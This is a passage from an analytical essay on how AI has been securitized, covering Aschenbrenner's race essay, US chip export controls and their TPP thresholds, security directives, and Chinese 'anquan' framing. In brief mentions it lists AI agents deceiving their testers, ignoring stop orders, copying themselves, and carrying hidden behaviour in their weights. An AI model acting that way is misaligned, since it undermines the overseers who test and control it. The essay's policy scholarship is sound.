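His theory predicted what happened next with AI. He had classed AI as a case of failed securitization before the Bletchley summit. Governments at the summit endorsed a warning about catastrophic harm, and then dropped it within fifteen months as the United States turned its attention to its rival. But anyone who thought the leading states had too much to lose from restraint on AI would have predicted the same thing.

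### From an essay to the White House

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had started an investment firm, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay about the coming decade. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, by about 2027, and superintelligence soon afterwards. He wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He thought the leading country would gain a decisive military advantage, possibly even over nuclear deterrents, so he expected the American government to take charge of development through what he called "the Project".

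Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He also claimed that perhaps a few hundred people in the world understood what was about to happen. Such a claim gives the speaker authority that the audience can't easily check. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) suggests why such claims might persuade people, arguing that they more readily accept an abstract threat when they have no direct experience to contradict it. This applies more to superintelligence, which nobody has used, than to chatbots, which most voters can try.

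Deogin counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and six of "humanity". Aschenbrenner used "existential" seven times, three times for an "existential race" with China and only once unambiguously for the danger that AGI itself poses to humanity. He worried most that China or another adversary would steal an AI system that could do AI research, just before such systems began to improve very quickly. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read the essay much as Deogin does, as a national securitization in which the United States stands for a threatened "free world".

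The counts fairly reflect the emphasis of Aschenbrenner's essay but leave out much of its reasoning. Aschenbrenner worried about losing control of superintelligence, and he wanted an American lead partly because a lead of one or two years, unlike one of one or two months, would leave time for an extra six months of safety research at the critical moment. In a comment on Deogin's essay, Stephen Clare objected that it treated national security as Aschenbrenner's goal rather than as a means of safeguarding humanity's future.

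Deogin replied that the effects would be the same whatever the motive. A country can use a lead for safety only if its leaders, having persuaded everyone that national survival depends on speed, notice that they are ahead and agree to slow down. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, carried on after Germany's bomb programme had failed. During the Cold War, Americans feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. These examples don't prove that a government could never use its lead for safety, but Aschenbrenner's plan depends on one doing so when the temptation to keep racing is greatest.

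Five months after the essay, the proposal for a national effort reached Congress. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent lawmakers its annual report on 19 November, along with the *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to MeriTalk, a government technology publication. The Commission's job is to report on the security implications of America's economic relationship with China, so its choice of threat is unsurprising. Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China. But Congress, the audience whose consent the proposal needed, did not establish the programme in 2025.

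The idea spread anyway, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites the Commission's report and Aschenbrenner's essay side by side in its footnotes. The paper also shows how the list of things to secure can grow once a rival is seen as the threat. It warns that a national project built from existing parts might install Chinese "trojan horses" in its own data centres, but that moving the supply chains to America would take years the country might not have.

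A race could also provoke the conflict it was meant to prepare for. If superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest, a rival that expected this would have a strong reason to attack first. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls the race self-defeating partly for this reason, and adds that secrecy might not help, since even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had published the 2023 extinction statement, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a company with a new defence contract. They started from the premise that states must protect themselves because no higher authority will. A state that tried to dominate the others with AI should therefore expect sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The three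 hoped that this expectation would deter every state from trying, as the prospect of retaliation deters nuclear attack.

Their proposal complicates the simple picture of national securitization because rival states are still the threat, but the remedy is restraint enforced by fear. This restraint is risky because governments would have to recognise a dangerous project in time, agree on what counts as one, and keep a strike on a data centre from becoming a war.

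### Speed as a security policy

In debates over ordinary regulation, the rivalry is mostly used to argue for less regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that a country should give up safety oversight because each month gained does more for its security than the oversight does. He found American companies making similar appeals. In its submission on the White House's planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

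Abiri holds that the argument for racing rests on three assumptions, which are that a country can keep the lead it gains, that regulation would slow the country down significantly, and that racing without safeguards would make it safer overall. He disputes all three. Against the first, he cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so he sees no sense in trading lasting safety for a temporary advantage.

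That figure weakens Aschenbrenner's argument less than it seems to, because a two percent gap on a benchmark can hide a larger difference in capability. He also believed that even a few months' lead could be decisive once AI began to automate AI research, and the acceleration that Anthropic reported in 2026 makes this harder to dismiss. Abiri's third point is stronger, because a country that wins by deploying a system it cannot control has gained nothing, and a terrorist helped by an AI model is dangerous whichever country built it.

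Lawmakers only partly accepted the case for speed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, after supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1. The states therefore kept the power to pass laws such as California's SB 53.

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, that July. The plan describes a race for "global dominance" in AI and compares it to the space race. Its more than 90 recommended actions include removing regulations that slow AI development, speeding up permits for data centres and exporting American AI to allies. Most of these are ordinary economic policies that don't require emergency powers.

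The plan also contains safety measures, which get less attention. It recommends research into how AI systems work and how to control them, government tests of frontier models for national security risks, and better screening of synthetic DNA orders. Officials who had made the rival state their main concern could still address dangers from the technology itself, even in a document about American dominance. But the plan does not propose slowing AI development or setting a joint limit with China.

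The national alarm had only mixed success by mid-2025, judged by the test used for Bletchley. American officials and lawmakers widely agreed that China was a dangerous rival in AI, but they had not accepted the crash programme that the Commission wanted. The most forceful measures, such as controls on exports of advanced chips, came from existing security agencies.

### Whether the story creates the race

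Deogin's most ambitious claim is that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the world he said he was describing. Once a government believes its survival depends on being first, it will race even if it has no real competitor, and its rivals will respond. By Aschenbrenner's own account, superintelligence might cost so much that only a mobilized state could pay for it. Deogin concludes that without the national alarm, progress would be slower and a pause would be easier to agree on.

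Clare replied that Aschenbrenner's argument was about incentives, which a different narrative would not change. Any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a lag of a few months might become permanent. A treaty would therefore be unstable, because each side would be tempted to break it and would suspect the other of planning to. Clare added that Deogin needed to show that national securitization was more dangerous than an attempt at cooperation that might collapse.

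Deogin admitted overlooking Aschenbrenner's passage on treaties, but still thought it poorly argued. States that mainly want safety might prefer a stable limit to a race that could end in war. Superintelligence also didn't exist yet, so neither side would have to give up a weapon it already had, as the United States would have had to in 1946. And even if a treaty were impossible, national mobilization would not necessarily be best, because governments could still use ordinary regulation and risk management.

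The evidence since then supports Clare's account of why companies build powerful AI. In January 2025, President Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, and private companies were still building the frontier models in late 2026. Customers, investors and competitors gave them reason to build without a war scare. Deogin's assumption that only a state could afford the technology now looks wrong.

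The story probably matters more for what governments do about the technology. Commercial incentives explain why a company wants to release a model quickly, but not why a legislator should see a safety law as helping China. Deogin is also right that Aschenbrenner can't prove a treaty impossible by saying both sides would expect it to fail, since a negotiation would try to change that expectation. The commenter Seth Herd drew the fairest conclusion, which was that Aschenbrenner had failed to show that his course was inevitable, but that the opposite course wasn't inevitable either.

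The national framing also came before Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, though the essay may have strengthened it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that militarization made up 43.7 percent of the codings in a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers.

### Predictions that fulfil themselves

Calling securitization inevitable can also promote it. In March 2025, Leicht argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that predictions that the state would soon take over AI were changing how people behaved. He used "securitization" more loosely than the Copenhagen School did, to mean any transfer of AI, or of decisions about it, from civilian and commercial hands to the national security establishment.

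Leicht thought that many of the people making the predictions stood to gain. Leading developers could win government contracts that newcomers could not match, and defence suppliers wanted customers. Safety advocates hoped that Republicans who disliked regulating AI as a commercial product might agree to make it safer as a strategic one. Everyone else then adapted to the trend they expected, and money and attention moved with them. Leicht joked that it was time to rename the safety institute, a few weeks after Britain had renamed its own.

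Leicht thought the evidence fell well short of the predictions. The Pentagon's AI contracts were a tiny part of its budget, and he saw no sign that it was hiring leading researchers or buying computing power on a large scale. When Trump presented Stargate, he spoke almost entirely about civilian uses. China's government supported its AI companies much as it supported its carmakers, and far less closely than it supported its arms manufacturers. Leicht also saw obstacles to a government takeover because private investors were already paying for progress and Trump's allies in the technology industry wanted the state to keep out.

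He has since proved mostly right about the scale of state involvement, but less so about its direction. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Together, the contracts were capped at $800 million, about 0.1% of a year's defence budget. That November, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that applies AI to scientific research using the national laboratories' data and supercomputers. In the order, he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

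The comparison is the best evidence for Leicht's mechanism, because the president used the Commission's analogy a year after the Commission did. But the Genesis Mission is not a military programme to reach AGI first, and the government had not nationalized the leading laboratories. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be unusual if a state takeover were imminent.

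It is also hard to show that the predictions caused any of this. Officials may have signed contracts because the models had become useful, and would have done so even if nobody had written an essay. Leicht allowed for this possibility, and accepted that an external shock could overcome the obstacles. He was less careful in calling securitization "irreversible". Secret programmes and defence contracts are hard to undo, but détente and the settlement of the Danish–German border show that governments can take an issue back out of security politics.

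### When national measures protect everyone

Deogin and Sears both treat the choice of referent object as decisive. They think that if a government sets out to protect the nation, humanity usually loses. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the result depends more on how the government describes the threat and which measures it takes. Some national measures also help other countries, intentionally or not.

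| Measure | National purpose | Likely effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on models' biological abilities; screening of DNA orders | Prevent a biological attack at home | Attackers everywhere find it harder to get help |
| Protection of model weights | Stop China from copying American models | Terrorists and criminals cannot easily get them either |
| Militarization of AI | Gain an advantage over rival armies | Rivals feel threatened and respond |
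| More state money for the AI race | Reach transformative AI first | Developers take less care, and agreements become harder |
| A strike on a rival's data centres | Prevent the rival from gaining an unbeatable lead | Major powers may go to war |

Safeguards against biological weapons are the clearest example of a measure that benefits everyone. Almost every government wants to stop private groups from acquiring such weapons, if only to keep its monopoly on force. A rule that an American company must obey also protects people in other countries from anyone who would have misused the company's model. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that a government can act at home more easily than it can organize a treaty, so national measures may be a step towards macrosecuritization. For example, states first gave up biological weapons programmes because of their own security calculations, and later negotiated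 the Biological Weapons Convention.

This history weakens Sears's theory by showing that one of his few successes began with states acting in their own interest. But it is an awkward model for AI, because one country's restraint can make everyone safer without guaranteeing that a rival will follow. The United States ended its biological weapons programme partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the risk of biological attack fell. Yet the Soviet Union built its enormous secret programme after signing the convention.

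Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the system. A government that makes companies guard their weights may be thinking only of China, but the same security also protects against criminal gangs. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect such protection to slow the spread of dangerous abilities. Deogin is less sure, and suggested in the discussion below the essay that poor security might discourage a race, since nobody gains much from spending heavily on a model that a rival will steal. The argument is clever but a bad basis for policy, because weak security would also let terrorists steal the models.

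Deogin also objects, more persuasively, that governments could require better cybersecurity through ordinary politics, without declaring a struggle for national survival. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already do this to some extent. Raising alarm about national survival may still help such measures get money and attention, particularly from politicians who would ignore an appeal on behalf of humanity.

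One document can include both kinds of measure without conflict, as the AI Action Plan does, because most of the helpful ones barely slow development. Guarding model weights even helps to preserve a lead. The two kinds conflict when safety requires delay, for example if a company needed six months to find out whether it could control a new model. A government that mainly fears the model can order the company to wait, but one that mainly fears China will want to know what Chinese laboratories would do in those six months.

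## Export controls, directives and secrecy as routine security practice

The American government has also tried to gain time by slowing Chinese laboratories. Its main tool is the export licence for advanced computer chips, which officials at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security grant or refuse. Since October 2022 they have decided which AI chips Chinese companies may buy, and since November 2026 they have also limited how much computing power those companies may rent abroad. They have done this under two presidents who disagreed about most other AI policy, mostly without anyone publicly declaring an emergency.

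### Security without a speech

The Copenhagen School studies how speakers persuade an audience that something is a security threat, whereas Didier Bigo and Thierry Balzacq study administrative routines. They argue that officials can make something a security matter by putting it on a list, requiring a licence for it, classifying information about it or screening the people who want it. In *Security Practices*, Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues (2010) treat a practice as a routine that combines physical actions, tools, know-how and assumptions people no longer notice. Such a routine can serve a purpose that nobody planned. Checking a buyer's name against a database is ordinary work for an export officer, but thousands of these checks can cut a country off from a technology.

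They use three ideas from French sociology to explain how such routines spread. A field is an arena in which professionals compete for resources and for the authority to define dangers. Habitus is the set of habits that people acquire in one setting and carry into others, so officials who have spent years keeping missile parts from Iran may treat AI chips the same way. The dispositif, Michel Foucault's term, is the network of laws, offices, forms and technical standards that connects these people. Bigo added that security professionals have a reason to encourage unease, because it confirms their role as protectors.

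In *The Policy Tools of Securitization*, Balzacq (2008) argued that securitization can happen without the assent of any identifiable audience. He studied how EU governments exchange information about terrorism, and advised researchers to look at what policy tools do as well as how politicians talk. Suppose country B's parliament rejects the air strike on A's power station. An official then adds turbine blades to the list of goods that need a licence for export to A. Traders start sending blades through country C, so another official extends the requirement to C. Five years later the list includes repair manuals and B has a department to administer it, though parliament never agreed that the smoke was an attack.

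*Moving Forward Together* (Bourbeau, 2014) found both accounts incomplete. Scholars who study only dramatic moments miss the slow build-up between them. Those who study only routine struggle to explain sudden changes, and they offer little help in distinguishing security practices from other administration, such as issuing fishing licences. Bourbeau suggested two ways of combining the accounts. A speech may start the process and routine then "lock in" the result, or routine may come first and a speech may later justify it.

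### How the chip rules grew

American chip controls began with a speech that few people outside the field noticed. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told a conference of technology specialists that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Washington had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead. Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both how fast it calculated and how fast it exchanged data with other chips.

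The Bureau of Industry and Security did not need to persuade Congress before restricting AI chip exports in 2022, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already let it restrict goods without first publishing a proposal or hearing objections. In Roe's terms, Congress had given its formal support to a procedure four years earlier, before anyone asked it to treat AI chips as a danger.

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with versions for China that exchanged data more slowly but did AI calculations just as fast. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed this loophole with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the limit on data exchange, introduced a new measure of computing power and required licences for exports to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Nvidia then designed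 the H20 chip to fall just below the new limits. In December 2024 the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips need.

A week before Biden left office, the bureau went much further with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips freely, while most other countries would have faced ceilings. The rule also controlled exports of the most powerful models' weights if their developers kept them private. Nvidia and several friendly governments objected. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. But according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the Commerce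 Department still claimed worldwide reach for American export controls, warning that using the Chinese company Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere would violate them.

The diffusion rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts of it still applied. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed licences to supply the foreign branches of Chinese companies, because that requirement predated the rule.

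### Calculating a chip's performance

The measure that the bureau introduced in 2023 is total processing performance (TPP). AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. The formula counts each of these steps as two operations and multiplies by the length of the numbers in bits:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

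Nvidia's H20 can perform 74 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368. On 8-bit numbers it performs twice as many steps, but each counts for half as much, so the TPP is the same. The H200 performs about 495 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

Under the 2023 rule, any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence for China, and the H200 was far above that threshold. Less powerful chips could also need one, depending on their performance per square millimetre. For a chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400, the limit was 3.2 per square millimetre. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9. Nvidia designed it to stay just below both thresholds.

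In January 2026, the bureau added a higher threshold for chip exports to China. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It presumes denial for chips that reach or exceed either limit.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | Direct export to China since January 2026 |
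|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

AMD's MI325X has a total processing performance (TPP) less than one percent below the limit. The bureau names it as an example of a chip that qualifies, so officials probably set the limit to fit products they had already decided to allow. Setting the limit is a political choice, even though a chip's TPP can be calculated exactly.

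### From a letter to a price

The H20's design let Nvidia sell it to China without a licence only until April 2025, when the government told the company by letter that it now needed one. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The public learned of this from a notice Nvidia filed for investors. In July the administration reversed itself and promised licences. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from Chinese H20 sales, and in December Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

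The bureau put the H200 policy into regulations with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A chip's sales to China may not exceed half of its sales to American users, and exporters must show that the sales to China will not delay any American customer's order. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. Exporters must also list any remote users who are based, or have parent companies, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

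The bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year and estimated that the form takes 29.7 minutes to complete. That estimate makes Bigo's argument more plausible, because procedure required officials to calculate the paperwork even when they were deciding how much computing power the main rival of the United States could have.

### The rule since 19 November 2026

In other countries, Chinese companies could still rent chips that they could not buy. On 16 November 2026 the bureau published a rule against this, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect three days later, on the day Trump met Xi Jinping, China's president, in Shenzhen. Following an executive order, the bureau now writes "Super Intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", even when referring to the chips in an ordinary data centre.

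The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the exporter knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H200 chips. Linked data centres count as one. A data centre that already rents out more than this to such companies has 90 days to get a licence. The bureau exempted the recommendation systems of shops and social media companies, saying they "do not pose the same national security threat".

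The bureau now also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. It thinks buyers in these countries are more likely to pass chips on. It has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. It has formally removed the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. None of the changes in its summary affects the January policy on direct sales to China.

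The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reports that by May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. In a country such as Japan, where advanced chips don't otherwise need a licence, a data centre can now rent Chinese companies only about a hundredth of that amount before its chip supplier needs a licence. Both routes require official permission, so they don't contradict each other, but it is hard to explain both numbers with a single theory of the danger.

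The bureau described its new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", which is almost exactly how Bourbeau expected routine to spread, with each step making sense because of the one before it. Officials first controlled chips going to China, then Chinese companies' branches abroad, and then foreign companies that rent computers to them.

By the test used for Bletchley, chip controls are the clearest extraordinary measure so far. Before 2022 the United States withheld such chips mostly from military users, and it doesn't normally tell foreign businesses which customers may rent their computers. The bureau justified the latest change by citing the threat of weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation". But Congress was the only audience to give formal consent, when it agreed to the procedure in 2018. The government therefore has the measure without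 having persuaded an audience that the threat justifies it, which Balzacq said could happen.

### A directive with a secret annex

Presidents can also assign security tasks by directive. In October 2024 Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI, which his executive order of the previous year had called for. He wanted the United States to lead in AI, its security agencies to use more of it, and someone to check whether the most capable models were dangerous. The memorandum divided the checking among agencies:

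| Agency | New task |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute, Commerce Department | Be the companies' main contact for voluntary tests, and try to test at least two frontier models before release |
| National Security Agency | Build the capacity for classified tests of whether models help with cyberattacks |
| Energy Department | Do the same for nuclear and radiological dangers |
| Department of Homeland Security, with others | Plan classified tests for chemical and biological dangers |
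| Intelligence agencies | Give high priority to foreign operations against American AI companies, and warn the companies |

Other parts of the memorandum covered visas for foreign AI specialists, electricity for data centres and weak points in the chip supply chain. A separate framework barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. A classified annex to the memorandum dealt partly with adversaries' use of AI.

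Most of these were small administrative jobs, but they changed who worked on AI. Academics and companies had publicly discussed whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and now government agencies were also studying the question and discussing their answers in secret. There is good reason for the secrecy, since publishing a detailed test of a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons would be dangerous, but it leaves outsiders having to take the results on trust.

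In January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order behind the memorandum and told officials to review everything done under that order. He did not revoke the memorandum itself at that point, and its central arrangement survived. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute that June, he kept it as the industry's main contact for testing and told it to work with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies.

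### Chinese models in American products

Officials and lawmakers have since applied security measures to the suppliers of AI models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese models with downloadable weights. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026), the chairs found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting these models because they were cheap, easy to customize and good. They called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They proposed barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and also wanted more American open models.

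The chairmen were making a securitizing move in the Copenhagen sense, with a named rival and an audience in Congress. Their remedy for AI models was a contract clause. Customs officers can't stop a file that anyone can download, but a company that wants government work will usually give the assurances the government requires about its software. Congress had already used this method for telephone networks in the 2018 defence act, which contains the Export Control Reform Act and also restricted federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment or dealing with contractors that use it.

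The danger of using a Chinese model depends on how a company uses it. A company that runs the model on its own computers does not have to send data to China. Hidden behaviour in the weights is a more plausible worry, because nobody can yet inspect a large model and rule it out. That would justify testing all models before using them for sensitive work, regardless of who made them. A ban based on the developer's nationality is easier to administer than testing, which may be part of its appeal.

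### What outlasts a speech

Biden's executive order on AI is no longer in force, but his administration's chip controls are. Morrison Foerster describes a long-term expansion of the controls "in fits and starts" since October 2022. Companies had built compliance departments around the early rules, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had staff to apply them. The diffusion rule had no comparable departments or staff when Trump's officials withdrew it, because companies had not yet had to comply. Bourbeau's idea of locking in fits both cases, since officials could easily drop a rule that nobody had yet made part of their work.

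The rules also give several groups a financial stake in them. Testing laboratories and trade lawyers earn money from the licensing system. The government earns a share of any H200 sales, which gives it a reason to approve them. Nvidia has a large interest in looser rules. In China, companies that make competing chips gain from a shortage of American ones. None of these groups needs to believe that AI threatens anyone's survival to have a stake in the rules, and a speech alone rarely gives so many people a stake.

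Routine export controls also limit what the public knows. American law treats most licence applications as confidential, so the public usually learns about a decision from a company's notice to investors or a leak. Since 2024, Commerce and Justice officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia chips on a large scale, as part of a wider inquiry into diversion to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that House Democrats were still seeking records of the investigation in November 2026. Exporters have to tell the government more and more about their customers, while secrecy makes it harder for voters to judge whether the controls work.

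This secrecy has limits. The bureau publishes its rules in full, including the formula, and accepts comments on the November rule for 60 days, but only after the rule has taken effect. It issued its main chip rules of October 2022, October 2023, December 2024, January 2025 and November 2026 as "interim final" rules. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that this category is often reserved for emergencies. The 2018 act permanently allows this shortcut, so no one has to declare an emergency to use it. The legal basis the bureau cites for its January 2026 policy also includes a national emergency over weapons of mass destruction that Bill Clinton declared in 1994 and presidents have renewed every year since.

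### Chips as bargaining chips

The best evidence against treating the export controls as securitized is that the Trump administration has repeatedly relaxed them in exchange for other things. When it let Nvidia resume H20 sales in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of a trade deal over Chinese magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip. In Wæver's theory, a government can't bargain over survival. If selling the chips threatened the nation's survival, taking 25 percent of the revenue would not reduce that threat.

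The administration has also bargained over its blacklists. In September 2025 the bureau extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. A month later Trump and Xi agreed on a truce at Busan in South Korea, and the bureau suspended the new rule in its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). In November 2026 its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. The trade truce expires that month, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology, writes that each side promised at Busan to avoid major escalations, especially over chips and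 rare earths.

These deals show that a president can loosen the controls for a price, but chips are still not traded like ordinary goods. Selling an H200 to a Chinese buyer still requires a licence, a laboratory test and a list of users. The concessions had also led to no shipments of the cleared H200s by the end of the Beijing summit in May, partly because China's government was holding up purchases for fear of depending on American chips.

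The November rule is harder to explain as a bargain, because Trump's officials tightened the controls three days before he met Xi and got no visible concession for it. Domestic politics explains the rule better, though they may have wanted leverage in Shenzhen. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that Bessent had challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier that month and that the Commerce Department faced growing scrutiny over Megaspeed. The bureau's own press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is an unusual thing for an agency to announce about its own regulation.

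Bigo's account explains this rivalry between departments well, because he expects security professionals to fight over who defines the danger. It explains less well why the controls tighten in one month and loosen in another. Routine keeps the licensing system running, but politicians decide how strict it is, and their decisions depend on Trump's wish for a deal, China's hold over rare earths and the latest scandal.

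The routine also makes the bargaining possible. Because the bureau decides case by case, Trump can approve H200 sales before one summit and restrict rentals before another without a vote in Congress. If Congress had banned the sales by law, he would have needed its votes to allow them.

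## Safety and security in Chinese AI politics

In September 2026 a Chinese standards committee published a catalogue of AI dangers, including chatbots that make things up, AI agents that deceive their testers, and foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. English speakers would call the first two safety problems and the third a matter of trade or national security. In Chinese, all three are risks to *anquan* (安全), a word that covers both "safety" and "security".

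### One word, two policies

The catalogue takes up much of the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards. The cover's English text translates *anquan* as "safety" in the title and as the "security" in "cybersecurity" in the committee's name.

The Chinese word "anquan" means both safety and security, and speakers usually tell which is meant from the word next to it. "Food anquan" is about poisoning and "national anquan" is about spies and armies, but "AI anquan" could be about either. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, the change almost disappeared in Chinese because both names are naturally translated the same way.

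The framework's first principle can go into English in two ways:

- "Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety."
- "Be inclusive and prudent to ensure security."

TC260's own translators rendered *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", as "safety". Suppose a company wants to release a new AI assistant. Officials concerned with safety would test whether it gives dangerous medical advice or ignores an order to stop. They could share the results with foreign laboratories, whose products might have the same faults. Officials concerned with security would ask what the assistant says about the Communist Party, whether its users' data leave the country, and who made the chips it runs on. They would probably keep the answers confidential.

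The explanation below the principle tells officials to leave room for experiments and mistakes, but to act promptly against risks to people's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and the survival and development of humanity. Officials could cite this passage to justify stopping an AI agent from copying itself or a chatbot from discussing the 1989 Tiananmen protests. "Safety" is a fair translation, but it doesn't convey to English readers that the principle can also support censorship.

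### National security with twenty parts

Xi Jinping introduced what he called a holistic concept of national security in April 2014. It covered 11 fields, from territory and the armed forces to culture, ecology and technology. Official lists have since grown to about 20 fields, with data and AI among the additions.

Political security comes first, and means keeping the Communist Party in power and the socialist system in place. Social security here means public order, not pensions. Data security covers who holds Chinese data and whether the data leave the country, and technological security covers dependence on foreign suppliers. A single product can raise all four problems. For example, an AI assistant that runs on American chips, sends its users' conversations abroad and helps them organize a protest would worry several ministries.

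Securitization theory is hard to apply to China because it depends on identifying when an issue leaves normal politics. A Chinese leader who calls AI a national security matter puts it in a category that already includes culture and the deep sea. The test used for Bletchley was whether anyone took measures that normal politics would not have allowed, but normal politics in China places few limits on the leadership. Since August 2023, for example, a company whose public chatbot could influence opinion has had to pass a government security assessment and register its algorithm. The chatbot must also uphold "core socialist values". An American president who demanded political review of every chatbot would be claiming an extraordinary power, but Chinese regulators were mostly extending rules that already covered other internet services.

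Juha Vuori, who has applied securitization theory to China, thinks it can work there even though leaders don't face free elections. They still need subordinates to obey them and the public to believe them, and they use the language of security to put an issue on the agenda, deter opponents or justify what they have already done. Didier Bigo's focus on administrative routine fits the chatbot assessments even better. Its weakness is that almost everything in China would then count as securitized.

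Securitization theory probably still applies to China in a reduced form. Analysts can use it to identify whom Chinese leaders are trying to persuade, and of what. Its distinction between normal and emergency politics is close to useless in China, so changes of emphasis within the security system are better evidence. For example, an official may change which danger he or she lists first, or a ministry may start writing about AI.

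### Raising the alarm to speed AI up

The political scientist Jinghan Zeng made the best-known attempt to apply securitization theory to Chinese AI in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021). He argued that the central government was securitizing AI to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. The government needed these audiences because it could not build an AI industry by decree.

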